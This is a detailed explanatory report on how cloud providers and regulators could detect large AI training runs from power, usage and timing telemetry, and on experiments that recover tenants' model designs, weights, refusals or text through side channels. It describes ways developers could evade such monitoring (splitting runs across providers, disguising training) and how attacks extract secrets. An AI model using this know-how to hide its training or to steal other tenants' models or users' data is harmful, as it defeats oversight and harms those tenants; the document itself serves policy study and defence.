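The hospital and the start-up would drop out at the first step. The second step could affect customers whom nobody suspects, because some of the readings come from real jobs. The paper suggests that providers with similar hardware could coordinate to build larger collections of readings. If these included readings from customers' jobs, competing companies would be sharing their customers' telemetry. Simulated jobs would avoid this, but they might not resemble real ones closely enough.

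At the fourth step, the AI developer would declare that it had trained three models of about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations each. If it had trained them at the same time, the network readings should show three groups of roughly 2,700 chips, with little data passing between the groups. Constant traffic among all 8,000 chips would contradict that account.

But the developer could say that it had trained the models one after another, using every chip each time. The second job might have started from scratch, or it might have continued the same training run from the weights that the first job produced. The traffic could look the same either way. To tell which happened, the provider would have to know which weights the developer had loaded, and that is customer content.

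A second estimate of training compute might help. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models let developers estimate it from their hardware or from the model's design and require them to keep records of their method, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A common rule of thumb for the design method is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's weights) by the number of tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) in the training data, then by six. By this rule, training a model with 130 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would need 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

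*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which Heim co-wrote for the Commission's research centre, recommends requiring both estimates because a large difference between them could expose a false report. It wouldn't expose this one, because three models of that size would account for nearly all the developer's computing, and so would one model with 400 billion parameters. Erben and colleagues also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. That could catch the developer without any data from its provider, but only once the model was available for testing.

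The automated classification could also be wrong. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if the provider reports false alarms to a regulator. They suggest that the provider could first ask the customer to explain, as a bank might ask about an odd payment, and report only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

Heim and colleagues propose spot checks for less risky activities. A provider could choose customers at random or respond to a warning sign, such as a record of breaking the rules or credible evidence that somebody has trained a powerful model without reporting it.

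Random checks are more likely to catch long jobs than short ones. If a provider checked a random tenth of its large customers each week, a customer on a 13-week training run would have about a 75% chance of being checked at least once (1 − 0.9<sup>13</sup>). On a two-week run, the chance would be 19%. If the provider kept its readings, it could also check jobs that had already ended, but it would then hold a detailed history of its customers' activity.

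### What the readings leave out

The paper's central claim covers only the kind and size of a workload, and leaves out the training data and any safety tests.

Biden's order shows why a regulator might want to know what data a model is trained on. It set a much lower threshold, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. By the calculation above, 38 H100s could reach that in 90 days. The hospital in the example has 64 chips in its eight servers, so its provider could no longer rule the hospital out by size. To apply the rule, someone would have to find out whether the hospital was analysing scans or genes.

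Safety tests are also hard for a cloud provider to check. Testing a chatbot mostly means asking it questions and recording the answers, which looks much like ordinary use from outside. Even if a provider could recognise a test, it wouldn't know whether the model had passed. The regulator's best argument for deeper access is that the law can require developers to test their models and reduce risks, but a provider can't tell from its readings whether they have done so.

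The size of a training run may also be getting less informative about a model's abilities. Erben and colleagues say the link has weakened, partly because developers now use more computing after the main training run, for example to have existing models write training data for new ones. The AI Act counts this work towards the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, but a cloud provider could easily mistake it for a model answering users' questions. One clue would be that the output stays inside the data centre.

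Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable for providers to read customers' code and data, and US law might not allow the government to require it. In *Compute Monitoring*, a 2025 article in a Harvard law journal, Lu argues that the government can probably make providers report objective facts, such as how much compute a customer used and when. Providers already record these facts for business reasons, so the Constitution gives customers little protection for them. The Stored Communications Act would still limit what providers could disclose voluntarily.

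Lu sees more serious constitutional problems with two other demands. If the government made providers search customers' content, courts might treat the providers as government agents, who generally need a warrant. Forcing providers to write software that breaks encryption could violate their freedom of speech, because courts have treated computer code as speech. Courts have not settled how far either argument applies to cloud computing.

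The automated checks could also face legal challenges. Lu reports that courts in cases about child abuse images have disagreed about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has looked at. A regulator that wanted to inspect a flagged training job could face the same dispute. A provider couldn't safely rely on its terms of service either, since courts are also divided on whether customers who accept them have consented to a search.

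### Providers with a stake in the result

A cloud provider makes a poor checkpoint if it has a conflict of interest. Google trains models in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself. Microsoft has close financial ties to OpenAI, and Amazon has them to Anthropic, so each provider benefits when its partner's models improve. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases.

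They suggest more outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and possibly provider licences that a regulator could withdraw. Regulators could also inspect providers at random and keep a register of chip sales to know how many chips each provider should have. A possible longer-term step is to limit the partnerships themselves.

A provider that competes with its tenant creates the opposite problem. SpaceXAI, which rents capacity to Anthropic, has no obvious reason to hide Anthropic's violations, but it could learn a lot about Anthropic by checking for them. A legal duty to verify workloads would give such a provider a reason to study its rival's network traffic, and perhaps a pretext for delaying the rival's jobs.

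Outside scrutiny of the provider's reports wouldn't prevent this. The provider could separate the staff who do the checks from those who develop its models, or an independent auditor could run the classifier and tell the provider only whether a job had passed. Heim and colleagues note that many industries restrict how platform owners may compete on their own platforms, and suggest that similar rules might help in cloud computing.

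### Training runs split between providers

A developer can also avoid a threshold by using several providers. Suppose it needs 38,000 H100s for 90 days. It could rent them for 30 days from each of three providers in turn, moving the partly trained model whenever it switches. Each provider would count about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a third of the threshold.

To catch this, the paper recommends recording the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer running 38,000 H100s is on course to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, so the first provider would have grounds to ask questions even if the customer left after 30 days. The rate would reveal less if the customer used all three providers at once, with about 12,700 chips at each. But training across several companies' data centres is slower and more complicated, because the chips have to keep exchanging data over long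 distances.

Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold makes it impractical to split the work across providers. Each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above today's largest models, the developer of a next-generation model would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. This argument only holds for models far above the threshold, because a developer aiming for 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need only three providers.

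Providers could detect training runs split between them by comparing their records, though this could expose commercial secrets and might breach competition law. The proposal calls for a technical system that lets them exchange the information privately, but doesn't include a design for one. A simple version would use a neutral body. Each provider would send it the names and compute totals of customers above, say, a tenth of the threshold, and it would alert the regulator only when a customer's combined total crossed the limit. Providers would learn nothing about each other's customers, but the neutral body would hold a list of almost everyone training large models, which would make it a target for theft.

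Such a system also has to recognise the same customer at different cloud companies. A developer could rent through subsidiaries with different names and owners on paper, and Heim and colleagues consider customer information the easiest level of data to fake. Matching names would catch careless developers, but finding determined ones would require the kind of ownership research that banks do on their riskiest clients.

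### What has come of the proposal

No government has publicly adopted all four roles. The American rule of November 2026 requires data centres to find out who owns their large customers, but mostly not what those customers run. The EU uses compute accounting but relies on developers to do the accounting. Erben and colleagues suggest checking developers' figures against cloud companies' data. They say the legal authority for this is unclear and that providers might resist to protect their clients' confidentiality.

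They also recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because the present one would catch too many models. The difference in training costs gives an idea of how many tenants this would spare. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated that a training run cost about $10 million at the lower threshold and $104 million at the higher one. Many companies had already spent $10 million on a single run, but very few had spent $104 million.

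*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a stricter scheme. Providers would log all access and usage under each user's identity, and regulators would inspect the logs. Providers would also have to refuse large amounts of compute to anyone whose identity they hadn't verified. Regulators could more easily catch a provider covering for a customer, but they could also see the activity of many customers who had done nothing suspicious. Heim and colleagues would leave most of that information with the provider.

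Neither version works well for developers that own their chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that cloud records don't cover private hardware. Heim and colleagues want their rules to apply to companies that supply their own compute, but accept that a regulator might have to inspect those companies directly.

*Beyond Training* (2026) discusses how providers could also keep records on customers who run finished models. It reports the objection that cloud checkpoints are partly obsolete because anyone can download capable open-weight models and run them in many places. The objection is weaker for training, since building such a model still requires a large cluster. A provider might be able to report that training run, but once the developer has published the weights, closing the developer's account won't stop anyone else from using them.

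## Experiments that tell AI training from other work by power and usage readings

Heim and colleagues built their 2024 proposal on the idea that a cloud provider can recognise a training run from outside, but there was little evidence for this at the time. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) had published readings from 3,430 labelled jobs on a computing cluster at MIT. The paper's best program used one minute of data to identify which of 26 neural-network designs a chip was working on, and was right about 93% of the time. But all the labelled jobs were training runs, so the data couldn't show whether training looks different from running a finished model ("inference"). *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed as an open question whether providers could classify workloads reliably from the data they already collect.

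Two studies from 2026 each distinguished AI training from inference and from non-AI work with at least 97% accuracy. That may still not be enough for a regulator, because reportable training runs are so rare that most of the customers flagged by a detector with even a small error rate would be innocent.

### Why training leaves a trace

Answering a question with a model takes only a "forward pass", in which the chip feeds the text through the model's weights to get an output. Training adds a "backward pass", which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error in the output, and an "optimiser update", which then changes the weights.

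The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) conclude in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. A provider doesn't know how much text a chip has processed, so it can't check this ratio directly and has to look at how power and memory use change over time.

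According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), the optimiser update is the most recognisable part of training. During this phase the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory, so its power draw dips briefly. In a large cluster, the chips must also exchange results at every step. They all calculate at once and then all communicate at once, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

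Average levels are much less useful than these patterns. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and measured how much calculation the chip did per byte of data it moved. In 101 of them the ratio was in the same range as for training, so a rule based on that ratio alone would have flagged more than a third of the configurations as training.

### Nine readings, once a second

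Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVIDIA's chips provide as standard: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of the server. Collecting them once a second doesn't measurably slow the customer's work, and doesn't involve the customer's code, data or weights.

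The two researchers made 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop's graphics chip to NVIDIA's B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They divided the readings into 30-second stretches and used them to build a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees.

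On runs it had not seen, the program classified 98.2% of the stretches correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training stretches (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others (its false-positive rate). Accuracy was almost the same for stretches of only five seconds.

The program was less accurate when it was trained on too few chip models. When trained on eight models, it was at least 99% accurate on the ninth. When trained on only one, it stayed above 90% if the training and test chips were both data-centre models, but often fell below 50% if it was trained on a consumer chip and tested on a data-centre chip. A provider can largely avoid this problem by collecting training examples from several of the chip models it rents out.

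The gaps in the test data matter more. The largest machine in the study was one server with eight chips, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain distinctive because the chips communicate so much. Heim and colleagues expect frontier training to show steady chip use and little internet traffic. The study also didn't test services that answer many users at once, a common use of rented AI chips. Its false-positive rate may therefore not hold for some of the customers a provider most needs to avoid wrongly accusing.

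### A current probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used one signal that an outsider can measure, the magnetic field created by the current in a GPU's power cables. They clamped a probe around the cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and recorded the field 10 million times a second. They collected 930 ordinary traces of five seconds each: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work. The AI traces came from 17 openly available language models.

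Their program, also a random forest, sorted the traces into the three groups with 97% accuracy. Labeling every trace "training" would have scored 55%. The test used language models absent from the data the program had learned from, which makes the result more relevant to a cloud provider, whose customers often run models that nobody else has.

Some conditions made the task easier than it would be in a data centre. Every training trace contained at least one complete optimiser update, but a large model might take longer than five seconds per step, so some traces would miss the update. The inference runs only processed input text, while real services also generate replies. All the traces came from one chip, so the study doesn't show how well the method transfers to other chips.

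Both studies also tested training that the researchers had deliberately disguised, and detection fell for the hardest cases.

Heim and colleagues cautioned that researchers in earlier experiments mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than in a working cloud. The same limitation applies to the newer experiments. Only a trial on a provider's real customers would show how much accuracy is lost, and the provider would need to know what those customers were running to check the results.

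### Timing a chip that nobody trusts

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an inspector can trust neither the server nor the chip's firmware (its built-in software), so any reading might be false. The inspector instead sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, because a chip that is busy with something else takes longer.

Some of their puzzles keep the chip calculating. One is a search for a number that meets a condition, another is a long chain of steps that must be done in order, and a third uses large matrix multiplications, the main calculation in AI models. When the researchers ran language models on the same chip, the puzzle answers generally came later, and larger models tended to cause longer delays.

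A different test checks what is in the chip's memory. The inspector fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and then, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that needs all of that data. If someone has moved the data to the server's slower main memory to make room for a model, the answer arrives more than a third of a second late. In one trial, the inspector could detect a model with 72 billion parameters from the delay because the model didn't fit beside the random data.

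These methods place a heavy burden on the customer. The continuous puzzles use extra power and slow down the customer's own work. The memory test adds little to either, but it would fill three-quarters of an H100's memory, typically 80 gigabytes, with random data while the customer was paying for the chip. The test seems better suited to chips that an operator has declared idle than to rented ones.

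The puzzles also measure how busy a chip is, not whether it is training, and the delays in these experiments came from inference. For now, the method could help an inspector find undeclared use, but not tell one kind of AI workload from another. Monfared and colleagues don't give false-positive or false-negative rates, and they leave open how much private information the timings might leak.

### What a 3% error rate means in a cloud

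Suppose a provider runs 100,000 workloads, of which 100 are training runs that customers must report. With Rahman and Tajdari's rates, a detector would produce

$$100 \times 0.989 \approx 99 \text{ correct alarms}, \qquad 99{,}900 \times 0.0306 \approx 3{,}060 \text{ false ones}.$$

With only one reportable workload in a thousand, about 3% of the alarms would be correct. In the study, where more than half of the runs were training, 97% were correct. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct.

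The detector could flag even more innocent customers, because it recognises training of any size and many customers train small models that no law requires them to report. If 10,000 of the innocent workloads were small training jobs, the detector would correctly recognise about 9,900 of them as training. It would also mistake about 2,750 of the rest for training, giving the provider some 12,600 alarms about customers with nothing to report.

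The calculation also assumes one decision per workload, while the study measured its error rates on 30-second stretches. A 90-day job contains 259,200 of those. If a provider flagged every job with at least one suspicious stretch, and the errors were independent, it would flag 98% of innocent jobs within an hour. Requiring most stretches to look like training would remove the random errors. But an innocent job that resembles training will probably still resemble it ten minutes later, so more readings of the same kind won't clear it.

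A provider can protect many more customers by changing what it does before and after classification. The most effective change is to sort workloads by size first, using bills. Suppose only 500 of the 100,000 workloads are large enough to be reportable, including all 100 that actually are. The provider classifies those 500 and wrongly flags about 12 of the other 400. It doesn't classify the remaining 99,500, so it can't wrongly flag the hospital or the invoice start-up in the earlier example. Only large customers, such as a weather service or a company that runs a popular chatbot, are still at risk of being wrongly flagged.

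The program gives each stretch a probability of being training, and the provider can also change the threshold at which that probability raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would want a low threshold, while a provider that doesn't want to bother its customers would want a high one. Suppose a higher threshold reduced the false-positive rate to 0.5% and recall to 90%. Among the 500 large workloads, the provider would wrongly flag 2 instead of 12, but it would miss 10 reportable runs instead of 1.

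That looks like a poor tradeoff, since most of the 12 could probably clear themselves by answering a question. The weather service, for example, could point to its published forecasts. If 10 of the 12 gave a convincing answer before the provider reported anyone, the regulator would hear about only 2 innocent customers.

| Procedure | Workloads classified | Reportable runs flagged | Innocent workloads flagged | Innocent workloads reported to the regulator |
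|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify everything and report every alarm | 100,000 | 99 | 3,060 | 3,060 |
| Select large workloads first | 500 | 99 | 12 | 12 |
| Select large workloads and raise the threshold | 500 | 90 | 2 | 2 |
| Select large workloads and ask the customer before reporting | 500 | 99 | 12 | 2 |

Asking first also has drawbacks. The 12 customers have to explain their business to the provider, which may be a competitor, and a customer that is hiding something is tipped off. If the provider didn't select customers by size, it would also have to question more than 3,000 innocent ones, and its staff would soon accept almost any answer.

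A detector is most useful when a customer denies training anything, for example by declaring that it uses its chips only to answer users' questions. The AI developer in the earlier example admits to training, and a detector couldn't show whether it trained one model or three.

### Who owns the sensor

Software on the server collects the nine readings, so anyone who controls that software could change them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant controls only its own programs and that the provider runs the operating system underneath. But on bare-metal servers the tenant runs the operating system too, so the provider would have to rely on readings that the tenant could change.

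The same problem arises when a company runs its own data centre and reports to a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari say that their method would need three protections in that case:

- The monitoring program must get its readings by a route that the operator can't tamper with.
- The chip must sign the readings, so that nobody can replace them with a recording of some permitted job.
- The hardware must verify that nobody has altered the monitoring program itself.

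Monfared and colleagues write that current commercial chips have no trustworthy usage monitoring of this kind.

A regulator with its own meter could at least check the power figures an operator reports. Rahman and Tajdari made a similar comparison on one desktop computer, between the power draw the chip reported and readings from a smart plug at the wall. During ordinary work, each extra watt the chip reported went with about 0.97 extra watts at the plug.

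Gargiulo and Kulp go further and propose that the auditor own the probe, so that the operator can't edit the readings. But the auditor would need access to the machines, and would probably have to stay on site continuously to make sure nobody interferes with the equipment. The experiment used one probe for one chip, so covering the AI developer's servers would take 8,000 probes. Checking a random sample of chips would be cheaper, but the auditor would need to be able to move the probes without notice.

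Fast power readings can reveal more than the kind of workload, so tenants have reason to be wary of such a device, but the auditor could limit what is recorded. Gargiulo and Kulp found that nearly all the useful information was in slow changes in the current. Their program was still about 95% accurate after they cut the recording rate from roughly 10 million samples a second to 38,000. An auditor who only wants to know whether a chip is training therefore has little reason to record at full speed.

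The operator and the inspector both have to be able to trust the sensor. The operator will worry that it steals secrets, and the inspector will worry that the operator has tampered with it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem for rival states, which can't turn to a common court. They recommend vetting the sensors extensively and restricting what they can do, and they expect the analysis to need separate computers that both sides trust. They would monitor only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, partly to leave smaller users alone. Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet, so a cloud regulator couldn't just buy it.

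### One meter for several tenants

An inspector could avoid touching any servers by measuring the electricity supply of the whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that works this way. The inspector owns the meter, which shows if anyone has tampered with it. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. The detector looks for the roughly once-a-second cycle in power use that a large training run produces. It follows the cycle as it speeds up or slows down, using a method that sonar operators developed to track a tone whose pitch drifts.

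When the operator did not try to hide the training, the program detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Kimpson and colleagues then combined the evidence from successive five-minute periods, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Over a simulated day, 3 of 2,000 runs that were not training set off an alarm. Combining repeated readings this way works far better than reacting to a single suspicious one.

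However, all of this data came from a simulation, and a real building may have regular cycles that the simulation left out. Servers that only read in users' prompts could produce such cycles, as could a large batch of test questions. The researchers also measured a slow oscillation caused by a chip's own power management. They suggest keeping a list of known harmless cycles for each building, which would require access to its hardware.

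A meter for the whole building helps protect tenants' privacy because it reveals little about any one chip, but it also can't identify which tenant caused an alarm. In the simulation, one job had 90% of the computing load (measured by peak power), and eight small training jobs shared the rest. The earlier example of a shared data centre is similar, because the AI developer has about 99% of the chips. An alarm there would point to the developer without anyone inspecting the hospital's work. In a building with ten tenants of equal size, any of the ten could be responsible, and the inspector would need a more intrusive check to find out which.

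The provider could prevent this by giving each large tenant its own section of the building, with a separate power feed and meter. The inspector could then read only the meter of the tenant in question.

When tenants share a partitioned chip, the chip reports each tenant's use of the processor and memory, but only a single power figure for all of them. Vamja, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances*, tried to divide that figure fairly so that cloud companies could account for each customer's carbon emissions.

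The researchers found that two calculations running together could draw much less power than the sum of what each drew alone. When they estimated two tenants' power separately and added the results, the total was off by about 40% on average. They could scale the estimates to match the measured total, but they had no true figures for the individual tenants to check the split against. An idle chip also draws power, about 85 watts for NVIDIA's A100, and someone has to decide how to attribute it.

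With one of the methods, a tenant's estimated share rose when a neighbour started working. Estimates based on each tenant's own usage patterns were steadier. The tenants can also affect each other physically. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* points out that they share the chip's power delivery even though their software is isolated.

In a carbon report, this kind of error makes one customer's emissions look somewhat too high. If a provider used the same estimates to detect training, the hospital's assistant could set off an alarm because of the invoice start-up's work on the same chip. Frontier training needs thousands of whole chips, so a provider that first selects workloads by size has no reason to divide readings from a shared chip between tenants, or to collect them for the regulator.

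## Experiments that recover tenants' secrets from the same kinds of signal

The power draw that reveals a training run can also reveal other things about the tenant, which makes it a side channel. Similarly, a household's electricity meter exists for billing, but anyone who reads it every few seconds can tell when the family gets up and whether they are on holiday.

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) lists the main side channels in AI hardware, including power draw, radio emissions, timing and memory use. Attackers usually want a model's architecture (its internal design), its weights or its users' inputs. They don't need to exploit a bug in the tenant's software or open its files. A co-tenant can carry out some of these attacks with software alone. Others need a sensor near the hardware, which an attacker would have to smuggle in but an auditor would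 have permission to install.

### Leaks between tenants on one server

Two tenants who each have their own chip can still share a server's main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that one tenant can use this shared memory to learn about the other. The attacker's program keeps reading its own data from main memory and times each read. When the victim's chip writes to main memory, the attacker's reads take slightly longer, because both chips' traffic goes through the same memory controller. In one trial with a language model, the delay was about six billionths of a second.

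The victims were language models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with some of their data in main memory, as may happen when a model doesn't fit on the chip. The longer a model took to answer, the longer the attacker's reads stayed slow. The attacker's estimates of answer length had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. The attacker could also infer whether a model had refused a request, because some models' refusals are shorter than their answers. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on refusals and on answers, reached 95.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

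Both figures are best cases. For the 0.99 correlation, the researchers set the answer lengths and counted only trials in which the attacker could tell where each answer began and ended. When the models could stop on their own, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.80. The attacker failed to separate the answers in three of nine trials with the larger models, and never separated answers a second or less apart. The 95.5% came from 44 prompts to the smallest model. On a model with 14 billion parameters, the attacker scored 65% and 82% in two trials and failed in the third. The attacker learned nothing from Mistral-7B because that model almost never refused.

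Song and colleagues also attacked a more typical commercial set-up, which ran vLLM, a popular program for serving models, with an add-on that stores data in main memory. In four configurations, the attacker couldn't tell a busy model from an idle one, possibly because the server wrote to memory only in short bursts. The tenants most at risk are therefore small ones that answer one request at a time. If the hospital in the earlier example ran its assistant on a whole chip in a shared server, a stranger might learn that the assistant had refused a patient's question, but not what the question was.

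*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) reports a leak in NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA chips in a server. The chips count the data crossing these links, and the counts can include other users' traffic. On Google Cloud, the researchers used the counts to identify which of 50 animated characters a victim in another virtual machine was rendering. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 88.6%, compared with about 2% for guessing. The victim used the same program for every character, so the traffic must also depend on the data the program processes.

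The researchers rented one server with four chips and divided it into two virtual machines themselves, so the experiment didn't show that Google would divide a server between two unrelated customers in this way. The spy also needed an old driver, because newer ones can hide the counters from ordinary users. The chips were V100s, two generations older than the H100.

An attacker inside the victim's own virtual machine could tell 18 programs apart, including ten neural networks in training, with an F1 score of up to 97.8%.

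### What a sensor can pick up

In 2022, Maia, Xiao and colleagues worked out the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable (*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*). Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their training detector around the same kind of cable.

An attacker may not have to enter the room. Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, picked up chips' radio emissions with equipment that fits in a backpack. They tested their program on 260 neural networks it hadn't seen before. It assigned 97.6% of the signal to the correct type of layer (a stage of the network's calculation) and got 94.0% of the layers' settings right. In a test on one chip from five metres away, the figures were about 87% and 82%, and a concrete wall made little difference. At seven metres, accuracy on layer types fell to 42%.

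These experiments used consumer graphics chips, each running one fairly small network. The researchers did not test models spread across several chips, leaving that to future work. In a data centre, the attacker would also have to separate one chip's emissions from those of thousands of others.

Weights are much harder to recover than architecture. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They placed a probe directly over the bare chip of a small NVIDIA board and sampled its emissions 20 billion times a second. They chose the network's inputs and typically needed 100,000 to 300,000 recordings. A model with 300 billion weights has about a billion times as many as they recovered.

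They also tried the attack on a language model with about a billion weights, from a metre away and through glass. After two million recordings, they could narrow down individual weights. In three tests, the correct value came first, fifth and twelfth on a list of 5,106 candidates. But they assumed they already knew the seven neighbouring weights, and they say the attack is not yet practical.

Stealing a small number of weights can be enough to copy a company's model, because many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of extra weights, and a thief can download the rest. Smaller tenants may therefore be more exposed to this kind of theft than frontier developers, whose entire models are secret.

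A record of which parts of a model process each token can reveal users' text. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, a component called a router chooses a few specialised parts, called experts, to process each token. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recorded only these choices in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They trained a program to turn the choices back into text, and it recovered 91.2% of the tokens in passages of 32 tokens.

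Some arithmetic shows why this is possible. The model chooses 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, so the choices for one token can carry at most

$$24 \times \log_2 \binom{32}{4} \approx 363 \text{ bits}.$$

The real figure is lower because the model uses some combinations more often than others and the choices in different layers are related. Nuriyev and Kulp put it at no more than 206 bits, but identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only about 17.6 bits.

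The researchers started with a complete and accurate list of the choices rather than extracting it from a physical signal. Others had already inferred such choices from a chip's performance counters. If each expert ran on its own chip, someone who could see which chips were active might also work out the choices. But readings taken once a second would badly blur this pattern, because a busy service processes many tokens each second.

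### Is telemetry "privacy-preserving"?

Rahman and Tajdari call their nine readings "privacy-preserving" because the monitor never accesses weights, training data or training settings. Gargiulo and Kulp also use the term for telemetry, although they cite several attacks that rely on similar signals. The term is accurate about what the monitor reads, but it doesn't establish what someone could infer from the readings, since the attackers in these experiments didn't read the victims' files either.

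Usage readings contain some information about a model's design. The best program in the MIT challenge could tell known neural-network designs apart. Rahman and Tajdari mention WAVE, a monitoring system that identifies the family of a running model with 87–93% accuracy. It uses 24 detailed counters and makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long. Both systems chose from a list of known possibilities, which is much easier than working out a secret design.

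Song and colleagues inferred users' activity from a timing signal. When they only sorted answers into short, medium and long, a coarse measure of how busy the victim was worked as well as the timing signal on most models. A provider's telemetry already includes a measure of how busy each chip is.

| Signal | Samples per second | What a regulator learns | What else someone could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
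| Nine built-in readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | 1 | Whether a chip is training | When the tenant is busy and how much memory it uses; no test on model secrets |
| Counters on the links between chips (Zhang and colleagues) | Reduced to 1 | Possibly which chips work together | Which of 50 characters a victim was rendering, with an F1 score above 40% |
| Current in the power cables, slowed down (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 38,000 | Whether the job is training, inference or non-AI work | No test |
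| The same current at full speed | 10 million | The same, with slightly higher accuracy | Probably architecture, which Maia and colleagues recovered from a similar signal |
| Radio emissions from metres away (Xiao and colleagues) | 8 million, reduced to 10,000 | Nothing it is likely to need | The types and settings of a network's layers |
| Emissions directly above the chip (Horvath and colleagues) | 20 billion | Nothing it is likely to need | 288 weights of a tiny network |
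| Choice of experts (Nuriyev and Kulp) | One set per token | Nothing it is likely to need | 91% of the tokens in short passages |

### Sampling rate as a privacy control

A sensor can reliably capture only signals that repeat at less than half its sampling rate. A sensor that takes 10 million samples a second can capture signals that repeat up to 5 million times a second, but one that takes a single sample a second is too slow to capture even the rhythm of a large training run, which repeats roughly once a second.

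Slow readings also contain much less data than fast ones. If each of the nine readings takes 10 bits, one chip produces about a megabyte a day. A model with 130 billion weights takes up 260 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a day of readings from one chip can't contain it. A probe taking 10 million samples a second produces about 860 gigabytes a day at one byte per sample.

This limit protects only large secrets. A training recipe may fit on a page, and the start date of a training run takes only a few bytes. The limit also weakens when someone pools the data. Readings from 8,000 chips over 90 days would total about 700 gigabytes, so their volume alone wouldn't rule out a leak of the weights. But most of that data would be repetitive, and nobody has shown a way to extract weights from it.

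Gargiulo and Kulp's program lost little accuracy when they cut the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 samples a second. It scored 94.6% at that rate and 92.1% at twice that rate, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The phases of training differed most clearly in patterns that repeat fewer than 200 times a second. An auditor might therefore need only a few hundred samples a second, but Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test such a low rate.

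The reduced rate of 38,000 samples a second may still be too fast to protect a model's architecture. Xiao and colleagues recovered a model's layers from a radio signal they had cut to 10,000 samples a second. Radio emissions and supply current are different signals, so the same attack might not work on a power probe's readings.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested the slower rates only on undisguised work. The hardest disguise they tried hid small training updates among long stretches of inference. A detector trained only on undisguised work caught it 30–74% of the time, and one also trained on their other three disguises caught it 48–88% of the time. They raised the second detector's detection rate to at least 98% by also looking for the short dip in power when the weights change. They distinguished this dip from an idle moment by comparing slow and fast changes in the current. An idle chip produces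 a tone at 500,000 cycles a second, which a slowed-down probe would miss. A regulator that expects cheating therefore has a reason to ask for faster readings, even though they are riskier for honest tenants.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much any monitoring feed leaks about a frontier model. The attacks so far have targeted much smaller models on one or a few chips. A frontier model runs on many chips, each doing part of the work, and its design may be unlike any in an attacker's collection. But a developer may serve the same weights for months, so whoever controls the sensor could collect far more recordings than these researchers had.

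A regulator could commission a direct test before it adopted a feed. A team of attackers would get exactly the readings the regulator would receive, and chips of the same type on which to run known jobs. They would then try to learn as much as possible about a large model they had never seen.

### Defences and their costs

Renting a whole server is the simplest protection against co-tenants, because no other customer uses its links or main memory. Frontier developers mostly do this already, but a hospital that needs only one chip would have to pay for eight.

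The provider could instead put tenants on separate memory controllers. In Song and colleagues' experiment on a two-processor server, the attacker saw a delay of 336 billionths of a second when the victim used the same controller, and 0.3 billionths when the victim used the other one. But a server like that could hold only two tenants who distrust each other.

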